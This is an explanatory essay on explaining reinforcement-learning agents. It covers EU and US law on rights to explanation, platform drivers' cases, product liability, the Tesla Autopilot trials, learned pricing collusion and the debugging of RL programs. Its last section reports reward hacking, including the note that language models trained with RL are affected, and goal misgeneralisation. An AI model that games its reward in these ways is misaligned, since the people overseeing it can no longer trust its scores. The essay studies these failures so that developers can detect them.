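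Some people will probably still lack a right to an explanation under the Act after December 2027. Under the Omnibus, the Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date only if the design later changes significantly. A company that has sold one unit by then can keep selling others of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. The exemption makes no exception for Article 86, so it seems to remove the right to an explanation too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. EDRi objects that the exemption encourages companies to release products before the deadline.

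RL makes the exemption harder to apply. A company may retrain an agent every month on new data, or let it keep learning while in use. The policy could then change completely while the network's structure and reward function stay the same. It is unclear whether this would count as a significant change in design.

### Duties towards the people in charge

The postponed sections also contain duties that mainly help deployers and regulators. High-risk systems must automatically record events, and deployers must be able to interpret the systems' output. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. These duties will also cover infrastructure safety components, which Article 86 does not cover.

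The records will matter most for later explanations, because an investigator reconstructing an RL agent's decision needs the observation it received, the action it took and the version of the policy in use at the time. The Act requires logs that make a system's operation traceable but does not list these items. If the logs recorded only actions, they would be of little use once the company had retrained the agent.

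American law has a rule about explaining medical advice from software, but the rule gives nobody a right to an explanation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on its advice. A company can still sell software that fails this condition, but it has to follow the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules for medical devices.

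An RL system for sepsis would probably not qualify. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA said that software for urgent decisions does not meet the condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The AI Clinician's table also gives no basis for its recommendations. The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026, but only Congress can remove the condition, because it is in the statute.

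### Drivers against Uber and Ola

Drivers have used the GDPR to demand explanations from the companies that manage them by algorithm. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered the ride-hailing company Uber to explain how it used drivers' data to allocate trips and set fares. It ordered Ola, a competitor, to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and fraud probability scores. In 2021 a lower court had rejected much of what the drivers demanded.

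The appeal court also ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. It found that human involvement in these decisions had been little more than symbolic, so Article 22 still applied. In October 2023 a Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply fully. The rulings did not depend on whether the companies used RL, so they would apply equally to an RL agent doing the same job.

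The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, gives people who work through apps more specific rights. By their first working day, the platform must tell them which automated systems it uses, the main parameters behind their decisions and how important each one is. Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports, so the platform can't avoid the duty by having an employee approve each decision. A platform that suspends an account or refuses payment must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply.

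Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, according to Ius Laboris's *EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). Before the deadline, the law firm CMS reported in *From gig to guarantee* that Hungary had taken no steps to do so. If a country misses the deadline, drivers there generally can't enforce the Directive against a private company and have to rely on the GDPR instead.

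### What should a platform tell a driver?

Suppose a driver in Amsterdam is waiting two minutes away from a passenger who wants to go to the airport. The platform's RL agent gives the trip to someone five minutes away, and the driver asks why. The agent had estimated how much each choice would earn the platform, in euros:

| | Driver who asks | Driver who got the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Fare | +50 | +50 |
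| Cost of the passenger's wait | −2 | −5 |
| Risk that the driver refuses | −10 | −2 |
| Value of other trips the driver could take instead | −14 | −13 |
| Total | 24 | 30 |

The third line is the fare multiplied by the probability of a refusal, which the agent puts at 20% for the first driver and 4% for the second. Below 8%, the first driver would have had the higher total. A lawful answer might read:

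> We offered this trip to another driver. Our system chooses the driver it estimates will bring the platform the most income. It used your location and your record of refusing trips. It did not use your rating or how long you had been waiting. You were closer to the passenger, which counted in your favour, but you had refused 20 of your last 100 airport trips. If you had refused fewer than 8, we would have offered you this trip. You can ask us to correct your record, ask a staff member to review the decision, or contest it.

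This covers the data the platform used and what would have changed the result. It also states the agent's goal, which an explanation based on feature importance could easily omit. The Court requires companies to explain the principles they applied, and for an RL agent the most important principle is usually the reward function. A driver who knows the agent maximises the platform's income can object to that goal, or to losing work for refusing trips that drivers are supposed to be free to refuse.

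The answer leaves out the other driver's refusal record, which is that person's data. If the first driver suspects the comparison is false, the platform may have to show the figures to a court or the data protection authority.

After the Amsterdam rulings, the platform would probably struggle to argue that losing one trip is not significant enough for the GDPR. The Court of Justice also applied the same rules to a refused contract of €10 a month, although nobody had asked it whether the effect was significant. The Directive makes the driver's case easier because it expressly treats access to work assignments as significantly affecting workers. From December 2027, Article 86 could also cover the decision, since the agent allocates work partly according to drivers' behaviour, but it would add little to the driver's existing rights.

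The platform's harder task is to make sure the answer is true. If it trained the agent with reward decomposition, it can read the figures in the table directly. Otherwise, it can rerun the policy it was using at the time with all the drivers and passengers the agent was choosing among, but with a lower refusal rate for this driver, and see whether the trip goes to a different driver. This requires complete records but no special insight into the network. If the agent assigned the trip at random in order to learn, the platform should tell the driver so.

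The Directive also covers patterns across many trips, such as a driver getting fewer good trips for months. At least every two years, platforms must work with workers' representatives to evaluate how their automated decisions affect workers, including whether workers are treated equally.

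## Who pays when a learned controller does harm, and what does an explanation change?

A pedestrian injured by a self-driving car probably has no right to an explanation under the GDPR or the AI Act. She can still sue for compensation, and the reasons for the car's behaviour may then become evidence. How much those reasons matter depends on what she has to prove.

### Fault and strict liability

Under fault liability, the injured person has to show that someone was careless, for example that a manufacturer skipped a test any competent manufacturer would have run. Under strict product liability, she only has to show that a defect in the product caused her injury, so a manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution may still have to pay.

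An unreadable policy can make both defect and causation harder to prove. An expert can compare ordinary software with its specification and point to the faulty line. A trained network has no such line, and there may be no specification either, because its designers wrote a reward function rather than a list of correct actions. To prove causation, the claimant has to show that a sound product would have avoided the injury. That means working out what a different policy would have done, perhaps over a long series of actions.

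Perlo, Robey and colleagues argue in *Embodied AI* (2025) that highly autonomous machines require new liability frameworks, and give the example of a robotic surgeon that removes a healthy organ by mistake. The patient in this example has a fairly easy case, because she can show that something went wrong without knowing why the robot did it. Proof is much harder when the injury could have had another cause, or when each of the agent's actions looks reasonable on its own.

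### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU has had strict product liability since 1985. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces the old rules for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.) Products on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules, so courts will apply those for years.

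Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. In May, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb expected Germany and Italy to meet the deadline but France to miss it (*The New EU Product Liability Reform*, 2026).

The Directive expressly treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that sells an RL controller is therefore liable for it much as it would be for a boiler. People can claim for death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files, and for the financial losses that follow. A driver who loses income because an agent assigns trips to someone else can't claim under the Directive, because his loss doesn't result from any of these harms.

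Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The test concerns how safe the product is, so a product can be defective whatever the reasons for its behaviour.

Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, so a company might have to do more than hand over a file of network parameters. But because the article covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, it does not clearly oblige a company to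 run new experiments on its policy.

The claimant still has the burden of proof, but Article 10 eases it with several presumptions:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires | Defect |
| The product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Defect |
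| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

The defendant can rebut any of them. The safety rules in the second row could include duties under the AI Act, according to Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*.

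The last presumption is the most important for RL, because an unreadable policy is a good example of technical complexity. A claimant who points out that nobody can read the network must still show that a defect or causal link is likely. Where courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, this may not be much easier than ordinary proof.

Two of the exemptions in Article 11 are particularly relevant to learned policies. Under one, a manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that probably arose after sale. But this exemption doesn't apply if the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control, which includes software it can update. A company that can still update an agent therefore can't avoid liability by arguing that the agent learned a dangerous behavior after sale.

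The other exemption applies if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was within the manufacturer's control. Member states may keep existing rules that remove this exemption, or introduce new ones for particular kinds of product.

The Directive covers only strict liability. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Someone who sues a hospital or a landlord for careless use of an AI system therefore has to rely on national law. Bird & Bird note that French courts, for instance, can infer fault from "serious, precise, and consistent presumptions".

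### A claim against a heating company

Suppose a company sells a controller for hot-water tanks in apartment buildings. Every evening, an RL agent decides whether to heat the tank to 60°C. It loses reward for using energy, for complaints about cold water, and for going too long without reaching 60°C. The last penalty exists because *Legionella*, a bacterium that causes a severe form of pneumonia, multiplies in lukewarm water and dies in hot water.

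One January, when electricity is expensive, the tank stays at about 42°C for 19 days. Waiting one more evening is usually harmless, but waiting 19 evenings in a row is not. A tenant called Marta catches Legionnaires' disease and sues the company under the new rules.

Marta starts with her diagnosis, a water sample containing the bacterium, and readings from the building's own thermometer. This evidence should make her claim plausible, so she can ask the court to order the company to disclose the controller's logs.

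She then has to show a defect. Tenants are entitled to expect that a hot-water controller will not let dangerous bacteria breed for weeks, and the temperature record shows that this one did. The court could well find a defect without hearing anything about the policy.

Causation may be harder, because Marta could have caught the disease at her gym. A laboratory can compare the bacteria from her lungs with those from the tank. If that isn't possible, she can argue that the court should presume causation because her illness is typical of this defect. Explaining the agent's decisions would not help either side here, because the dispute is about where she was infected.

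Marta could therefore win without anyone explaining the policy. An explanation becomes more useful when the company defends itself, for example by claiming that a maintenance firm had fitted a faulty sensor, which reported 61°C when the water was at 42°C. If the controller's log shows that the agent observed 61°C, the company can replay those evenings with the correct temperature. If the policy then heats the tank, the sensor error explains why the agent didn't.

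This might help the company recover money from whoever supplied the sensor, but it may not defeat Marta's claim. She can reply that a safe controller should notice when a tank supposedly stays at 61°C for 19 days without heating. If the controller was defective for that reason, the maintenance firm's mistake does not reduce what the company owes her.

Now suppose the log shows that the sensor worked and the agent observed 42°C every evening. If the company trained the agent with reward decomposition, it can look up why the agent waited:

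| Expected return | Heat tonight | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | −30 | −12 |
| Complaints about cold water | 0 | −2 |
| Penalty for not reaching 60°C | 0 | −10 |
| Total | −30 | −24 |

The agent waited because the energy it saved outweighed the hygiene penalty. The expected penalty would have had to exceed about 16 to change the decision. This threshold is approximate because an agent trained with a larger penalty would also act differently on later evenings.

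This explanation counts against the company. Marta doesn't need it for her strict liability claim, but in a claim based on fault it would be strong evidence that the company had set the penalty carelessly. The evidence would be even stronger if the company's engineers had produced the same table before the company sold the controller. Releasing a better version after the accident would not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

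Under the Directive, a company gains little by not examining its agents. It has to pay for a defect whether or not it knew about it, and the exemption for undiscoverable defects depends on the objective state of knowledge, not on what the company chose to find out. Better explanation methods should make that exemption harder to use, since more defects will be discoverable. In this case, the company could have found the fault by simulating an expensive January. A company has more reason to stay ignorant where liability or the size of the damages depends on what it knew.

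A company also benefits from understanding its agent if the court presumes a defect because proving one is too difficult. The company then has to show that the controller was sound, and can't just say that the network is too complicated to understand. But it could do much of this by replaying the policy under many conditions, without interpreting the network. The court would also have to check the fidelity of any explanation, since each side could pick the one that suits it best. Logs can be incomplete or wrong too, but their meaning is harder to dispute.

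### What decided the Autopilot cases

No reported case on automated driving seems to have depended on a policy trained with RL. The best-known cases concern Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and RL was not an issue in them. They are still useful because the claimants had to prove what a complex automated system did and that it was to blame.

In April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

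Quimbee, a legal education site, lists three design defects that experts alleged in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Drivers who had taken their hands off the wheel for too long could immediately switch Autopilot back on by shifting into park and then into drive. Drivers could use Autopilot on any road with lane markings, although Tesla had designed it for divided highways with limited access. Autopilot also failed to warn McGee or brake when it detected obstacles. Only the third concerns the car's decisions just before the crash. People could establish the other two by examining how the system worked in general.

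Judge Beth Bloom let the design claims go to trial in 2025. Stempel (2025) reports that she found sufficient evidence that defects in Autopilot were a "substantial factor" in the injuries, and gave weight to McGee's testimony that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She dismissed the claim of a manufacturing defect. An RL agent that behaves as it was trained to would raise a similar issue, since the fault would lie in the design rather than in one defective copy.

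The most important evidence about the crash itself was a "collision snapshot", a record of what the car's cameras had detected. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car sent the snapshot to Tesla's servers moments after the crash. Tesla said for years that it didn't have the data. In 2024 a hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer and used it to make an annotated video.

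In the video, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. It plans a path through where the couple were standing. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in 1.9 seconds and 116 feet in 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the system had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer argued from the same video that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road.

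The video doesn't show why the software planned that path, and neither side's argument depended on knowing why. The plaintiffs needed to show that the car had detected something and given no warning, while Tesla needed to show that an attentive driver could have stopped.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Jurors normally give no reasons, so we can't be sure which evidence persuaded them. The fact that data had been missing may have mattered as much as what the data showed. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data probably had a significant impact on the verdict. The judge did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld it intentionally. Under the EU's new rules, failing to disclose such a record could lead a court to presume that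 the car was defective.

Tesla argued that McGee was solely to blame and that the company owed no punitive damages because it had not shown "reckless disregard for human life". In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, lists the case as pending before a federal appeals court.

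Other cases have depended on whether Autopilot was controlling the car at all. In 2023 a California jury sided with Tesla over a crash that killed the driver, Micah Lee. Fortune (2023) reports that the plaintiffs blamed a defect for a sharp swerve, while Tesla said there was no evidence that Lee had switched Autopilot on.

In June 2026 a Texas family sued Tesla after a Model 3 crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver blamed Autopilot (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). Federal investigators then found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). An explanation of Autopilot's decisions would be of little use if the driver had overruled them, though the family could still argue that the car should have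 prevented this.

### Pricing agents that learn to charge more

RL agents can also do harm without injuring anyone, for example by learning to keep prices high. The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover customers who overpay, so they have to rely on competition law. That law mainly covers agreements between competitors, and it is unclear whether two agents that learn this behaviour have anything like an agreement.

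In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market in which two firms each used a Q-learning agent to set prices. In every period, the agents chose from 15 prices, knowing only what both had charged in the previous period. Each agent's reward was its own firm's profit. Nobody told the agents to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

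The researchers measured the result as

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where π̄ is the average profit after training, π^N is the profit under normal competition, and π^M is the profit if the firms acted as a monopoly. If competition would earn each firm 20, a monopoly would earn it 30 and the agents earn 28, then Δ is 80%. Across a wide range of training settings, the agents reached between 70% and 90%.

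High profits alone did not show that the agents had learned to collude, because they might have failed to find better prices. Economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices that firms sustain by punishing anyone who undercuts the others. The researchers could read each agent's whole policy, a table with one price for each of 225 situations, but could not describe a typical strategy because the tables differed too much between runs.

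So Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to cut its price for a single period and watched the other's response. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other agent cut its price to about 1.54 in the next period, and then both gradually returned to the original price. In more than 95% of cases, the agent forced to cut its price earned less overall than if it had kept its price up. They concluded that the agents had learned to punish price cuts.

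They had another reason for this reading. After a small forced price cut, both agents lowered their prices even further before returning, which would be unlikely if the system were merely drifting back to its resting point.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents and found the same pattern. They then forced one agent to *raise* its price, which should not provoke a rival that only punishes undercutting. In 960 pairs, the rival cut its price anyway. In 914 pairs, all 225 situations eventually led to the same price or cycle of prices, so the agents would have returned there after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had seen much the same in 92% of their runs but interpreted it as cooperation restarting after punishment.

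The price-rise test isn't decisive, because a firm could punish any departure from the usual price, including an increase. The results on profit are stronger evidence. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that a one-period price cut is usually unprofitable, but they calculated that the best long-term plan against each agent's fixed policy raised profits by 17.5% on average. On this view, prices stayed high because the agents never tried the strategies that would have earned them more against their partners. When the researchers paired agents that had trained separately, a similar index based on prices fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

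Their findings apply to simple agents in one simulated market. When they trained five pairs until behaviour was stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the gain from the best plan was smaller, at 10.4%. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) also proves that, under certain conditions, Q-learning firms learn to respond to a price cut by returning permanently to competitive prices. So RL agents may be able to learn real punishment strategies, even if the agents in this simulated market did not.

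Either way, customers pay more. The explanation matters legally because of what a court might infer from it. If a prosecutor showed a judge only the forced price cut and the response, the response would look like retaliation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso warn against drawing this conclusion without further tests, such as forcing a price rise or pairing the agent with a new rival. These tests require access to the trained policies, because no one can tell from market price records what an agent would have done in other circumstances.

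Even a proven punishment strategy might not be illegal. Calvano and colleagues note that competition policy typically targets explicit agreements, and these agents made none. American courts have long allowed firms to match each other's prices knowingly, as long as each decides for itself. An explanation of the policy can show how an agent responds to its rival, but it can't prove an agreement that the firms never made.

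An explanation might still reveal something about intent. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) points out that a firm could program the same kind of collusive rule directly. The code would then show its intention. A firm that uses RL may ask only for profit and not know what the agent will learn. But if it runs the forced price cut in a simulator, sees what looks like retaliation and keeps using the agent, it can no longer claim ignorance. As with the heating company, the explanation would count against the firm that produced it, though knowledge without an agreement may not be enough for liability.

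Recent American law has focused on pricing software that competitors share. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (August 2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The hotels remained free to ignore its recommendations, and the court held that the licences did not restrain competition between them. A California law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. The law defines such an algorithm as one that two or more people use and that uses competitors' data.

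Neither development would do much about the agents in these experiments. Each firm had its own agent, which learned separately and needed only the rival firm's prices. If both firms had bought their agents from the same supplier, the California law might apply, but a claimant would still have to prove conspiracy or coercion.

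## Why is a failing RL agent so hard to debug?

The heating company's engineers had set one penalty too low, a fault that was easy to describe once someone had found it. But developers usually start with an agent that performs badly or behaves oddly, a program that ran to the end without reporting an error, and dozens of design decisions that could be responsible.

Questions on Stack Overflow, a programming help site, give a rough idea of the difficulty. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati et al., 2021) found that questions about deep RL waited a median of 13 hours for an answer that the asker accepted. Earlier research on deep learning in general had reported an average of under five hours, even for difficult questions. Nikanjam and colleagues attribute the wait to the complexity of RL systems and a shortage of people who know enough to answer.

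### Four parts that can go wrong

Building an agent involves reward design, a training algorithm, an observation encoding and a network architecture. Each has its typical faults.

In reward design, developers decide what earns the agent points. *μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) mentions four-legged robots whose reward combines speed with penalties for vibration and energy use. Developers must weight each component, and if the energy penalty is too heavy, the robot may score highest by standing still. Another common fault is a reward so rare that the agent never finds it by chance and has nothing to learn from.

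The training algorithm turns experience into a policy. Its settings include the discount factor, how often the agent tries a random action, and how much past experience it keeps to learn from. The algorithm must also track when an episode (one complete attempt at the task) ends. The Q-learning rule adds the value of the next situation to the reward, so if the program misses the end of an episode, the agent learns to expect more rewards when none can follow.

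The observation encoding can leave out information the agent needs. For example, a single frame of a ball game doesn't show which way the ball is moving. The encoding can also put measurements on very different scales, with one in thousands and another in fractions, which makes learning harder.

The network architecture limits which policies the agent can learn. A network may be too small for the task, or its last layer may have the wrong form. Nikanjam and colleagues describe a network that should estimate rewards but ends in a sigmoid, which maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. Such a network can't estimate a reward of 9.5, however long it trains.

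The boundaries between these parts are partly a matter of convention. Thomas and colleagues put the discount factor under the reward function, which also makes sense because discounting affects which rewards the agent goes after.

### Why there is no error message

Few of these faults stop the program. It runs whether the discount factor is 0.3 or 0.99, and a network will process badly scaled observations like any other numbers. The developer also has no list of correct actions to compare with the agent's choices, so often the only sign of a fault is a low score, which might also mean that the task is hard or the agent needs more training.

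Nikanjam and colleagues describe a Stack Overflow user whose agent got stuck at a low reward on CartPole, a pole-balancing exercise. The code ran normally, but the agent always took the action its network rated highest, so it never learned what the other actions would have earned. The accepted answer added a couple of lines that made the agent act at random with a probability that starts at 100% and halves every 30 episodes.

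Training error, the usual measure of progress in machine learning, is also less informative for RL agents. A classifier's error should generally fall during training, because its examples stay the same. Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* that an RL agent's error does not necessarily follow its performance, because the agent produces new examples as it learns. For example, an agent's error may rise because it has improved enough to reach a new part of a maze.

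### One symptom, four causes

Suppose an agent moves around a grid that contains two treasures. A small one, worth 1, is always two steps from the start. A large one, worth 10, is six steps from the start, on a square picked at random from 20 candidates in each episode. The episode ends when the agent reaches either treasure or has taken six steps, so it can collect at most one.

With a discount factor of 0.99, going to the small treasure has a return of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. Going to the large one has a return of 0.99⁵ × 10 = 9.51. (As before, discounting starts only at the second step.) The agent should therefore take the large treasure. Instead, the trained agent goes to the small one every time. A single fault in any of the four parts could cause this:

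| Fault | Part | Return from small treasure | Return from large treasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.99 | 9.51 |
| Program clips rewards at 1 | Reward design | 0.99 | 0.951 |
| Discount factor is 0.3 | Training algorithm | 0.3 | 0.024 |
| Observation omits the large treasure | Observation encoding | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Network ends in a sigmoid | Network architecture | 0.99 | 0.951 |

The returns are the ones the agent would learn to expect. Clipping caps every reward at a fixed maximum. Developers often use it to keep learning stable, but here it makes the two treasures equally valuable, so the agent chooses the nearer one. With the low discount factor, a reward six steps away is worth almost nothing.

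The agent that can't see the large treasure could guess where it is, but it would be right only one time in 20, so a guess would be worth 0.48 on average (9.51 / 20). If the treasure had always been in the same place, the agent could have learned to walk there without seeing it, and the developer might never have noticed the fault. The sigmoid has nearly the same effect as clipping because it prevents the network from giving any action a value above 1.

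The clipping and discount faults come from a similar grid in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, which proposes them as test cases for explanation methods.

Watching the agent wouldn't help, because it takes the same two steps in all four cases. The developer has to look at internal quantities instead:

| Fault | Q-value for approaching the large treasure from two steps away | Largest reward the training algorithm received | Does the observation change when the large treasure moves? |
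|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 10 | Yes |
| Program clips rewards at 1 | 0.99 | 1 | Yes |
| Discount factor is 0.3 | 3 | 10 | Yes |
| Observation omits the large treasure | 0.5 | 10 | No |
| Network ends in a sigmoid | 0.99 | 10 | Yes |

No two rows are the same, so together these checks identify the fault. But clipping and the sigmoid lead to practically the same Q-values, so a developer could not tell them apart from an explanation based only on Q-values. The developer could tell them apart from the log of rewards, or from the training error, because the sigmoid network keeps predicting about 1 for a step with a reward of 10.

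Real readings would be messier than those in the table, which assumes that the agent reached the large treasure often enough in training to learn its value. If it explored too little, it might never have got there, which would be a fifth cause. The developer could read the discount factor straight from the settings, but a real program has dozens of settings, most of them defensible, and 0.3 would stand out only to someone who already suspected that the agent was short-sighted.

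### Catalogues of real faults

Nikanjam and colleagues compiled the first catalogue of faults in deep RL programs. They inspected 329 Stack Overflow posts and 432 GitHub issues, and discarded ordinary programming errors, faults in the RL libraries themselves and cases with no clear cause. That left 27 faults, which they sorted into 11 types under four headings: interaction with the environment, exploration, network updates and the network's output layer.

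To check the catalogue, they asked 19 developers and researchers which types of fault they had encountered. On average, 71% had encountered a given type. Of the 19 respondents, 89% had encountered missing exploration, the fault in the CartPole example, and 63% considered it both serious and hard to deal with.

The four headings cover the training algorithm well but hardly address rewards or observations. Three survey respondents raised problems with defining the task, including its reward function, but Nikanjam and colleagues did not count these as faults in the program. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of software, though it leaves out much of what a developer must consider when an agent fails.

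Thomas and colleagues filled much of this gap. They used 2,787 posts to identify 48 types of fault, including badly designed rewards, unsuitable discount factors, observations that hide crucial information, and networks that don't suit the task. They focused on developers who use ready-made algorithms, so they dropped several of the earlier types, some of which occur only when people write an algorithm from scratch.

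Neither catalogue shows how common each fault is, because both rely on developers who asked for help or recorded a fix and so miss faults that nobody noticed.

### Luck and small print

Developers who correct a suspected fault and retrain an RL agent can't reliably tell from its score whether the correction helped, because the score also depends on luck. Training uses random numbers to set the network's starting values and choose exploratory actions, and a number called the random seed determines those random numbers.

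In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten agents to control HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using the same algorithm (TRPO) and settings but different random seeds. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves (graphs of the score during training) differed significantly (p = 0.0016). Other ways of splitting the ten runs would presumably have given smaller differences. But a developer who had changed a setting between the two groups would have seen only this split, and would have attributed the difference to the change.

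The standard remedy is to run every test with several seeds, which takes a lot of computation. A developer who tests corrections for four suspected faults with five seeds each, alongside five runs of the original program, needs 25 training runs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still warns that one lucky seed is not evidence.

Choices that seem minor can also have large effects. Henderson and colleagues trained HalfCheetah agents with PPO, another standard algorithm. The average final return was 2,201 when the policy network had two layers of 64 units, but −1,180 when it had layers of 400 and 300 units. They also compared three published versions of TRPO on this task, using the same network sizes, and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205.

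Some of these differences come from code that research papers barely mention. PPO's inventors presented it as an improvement on TRPO, thanks mainly to a new way of limiting how far the policy can move in one update. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine further changes in the standard PPO code, including reward clipping and rescaled observations. They ran both algorithms with and without such additions. These are the average returns for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot:

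| Algorithm | Without the additions | With the additions |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,043 | 2,466 |
| PPO | 2,142 | 2,513 |

The additions raised the return by 423 for TRPO and 371 for PPO, while switching from TRPO to PPO raised it by 99 at most. Each figure is an average over at least 80 agents, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. On two other robots, the additions again mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

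A developer who installs a PPO library may be clipping rewards without having chosen to. Switching libraries to see whether the problem disappears won't isolate the cause, because it changes many such details at once. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) reports that even the high-performing versions of PPO differed significantly in nine games.

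### When the score itself is wrong

In the cases so far, the developer could at least tell from the score that something was wrong. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) tested how reliable this sign is. In four simulated tasks, they corrupted the data that passes between the environment and the training program, for example by replacing a reward with zero or an observation with the previous one. They changed anything from a single value to all of them.

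Unless a fault affected every value, checking whether the score had risen by a set amount caught at most one faulty run in ten. Comparing the final score with those of ten healthy runs caught at most 21% of them. Variation between random seeds was the main obstacle, because changing one value typically moved the final score no more than changing the seed did.

A fault can even produce a perfect score. In Pendulum, one of the four tasks, the best possible return is 0. When Gou and Lu set every reward to zero, the log recorded a return of 0, although the true returns were between −1,196 and −1,639.

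The method that caught every fault needed no insight into the policy. Gou and Lu recorded each step on both sides of the connection and compared the two records, which added a median of 3% to the training time on Pendulum. This can't detect a badly chosen reward or discount factor, since the records would still match, but it rules out faults that would make them differ.

Most of the faults that escaped the score checks did little harm to the policy. Of 728 such runs, 723 produced agents that scored no more than three standard deviations below the healthy average. The greater danger is that false records can lead researchers to wrong conclusions. For example, in one mode, version 1.3 of Gymnasium, a library of RL environments, left the first reward of nearly every episode out of its statistics.

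### Failures that look like success

In reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation, the training score is high and the log is accurate, so the developer has no obvious reason to look for a fault.

The robot vacuum cleaner that ejects its dust to keep cleaning is a case of reward hacking, which also affects language models trained with RL. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* suggests another case, an agent that controls traffic lights and earns reward for the number of cars it lets through per second. The agent could raise that number by switching the lights rapidly back and forth, even as the queues grew longer. Its learning curve would look excellent because the curve plots the reward that the agent is exploiting. The developer needs a second measure, such as queue length, to notice the problem.

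Watching the agent can also help. Henderson and colleagues found that a simulated swimmer could earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. The learning curve suggested that it was learning to swim, but videos showed that it wasn't.

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is exactly right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) defines it as a failure in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one it was trained on. In the paper's best-known experiment, an agent plays CoinRun, a game where it must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else earns any. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally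 ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

The failure comes from the training levels, where "get the coin" and "go right" always earned the same reward. None of the four parts caused it. The agent is rewarded only for getting the coin, the algorithm works, the screen shows where the coin is, and the network can learn to pursue the coin, since agents trained on more varied levels do so.

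Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. These remedies are easy, but a developer will only try them after realising that the agent may not be pursuing the coin.

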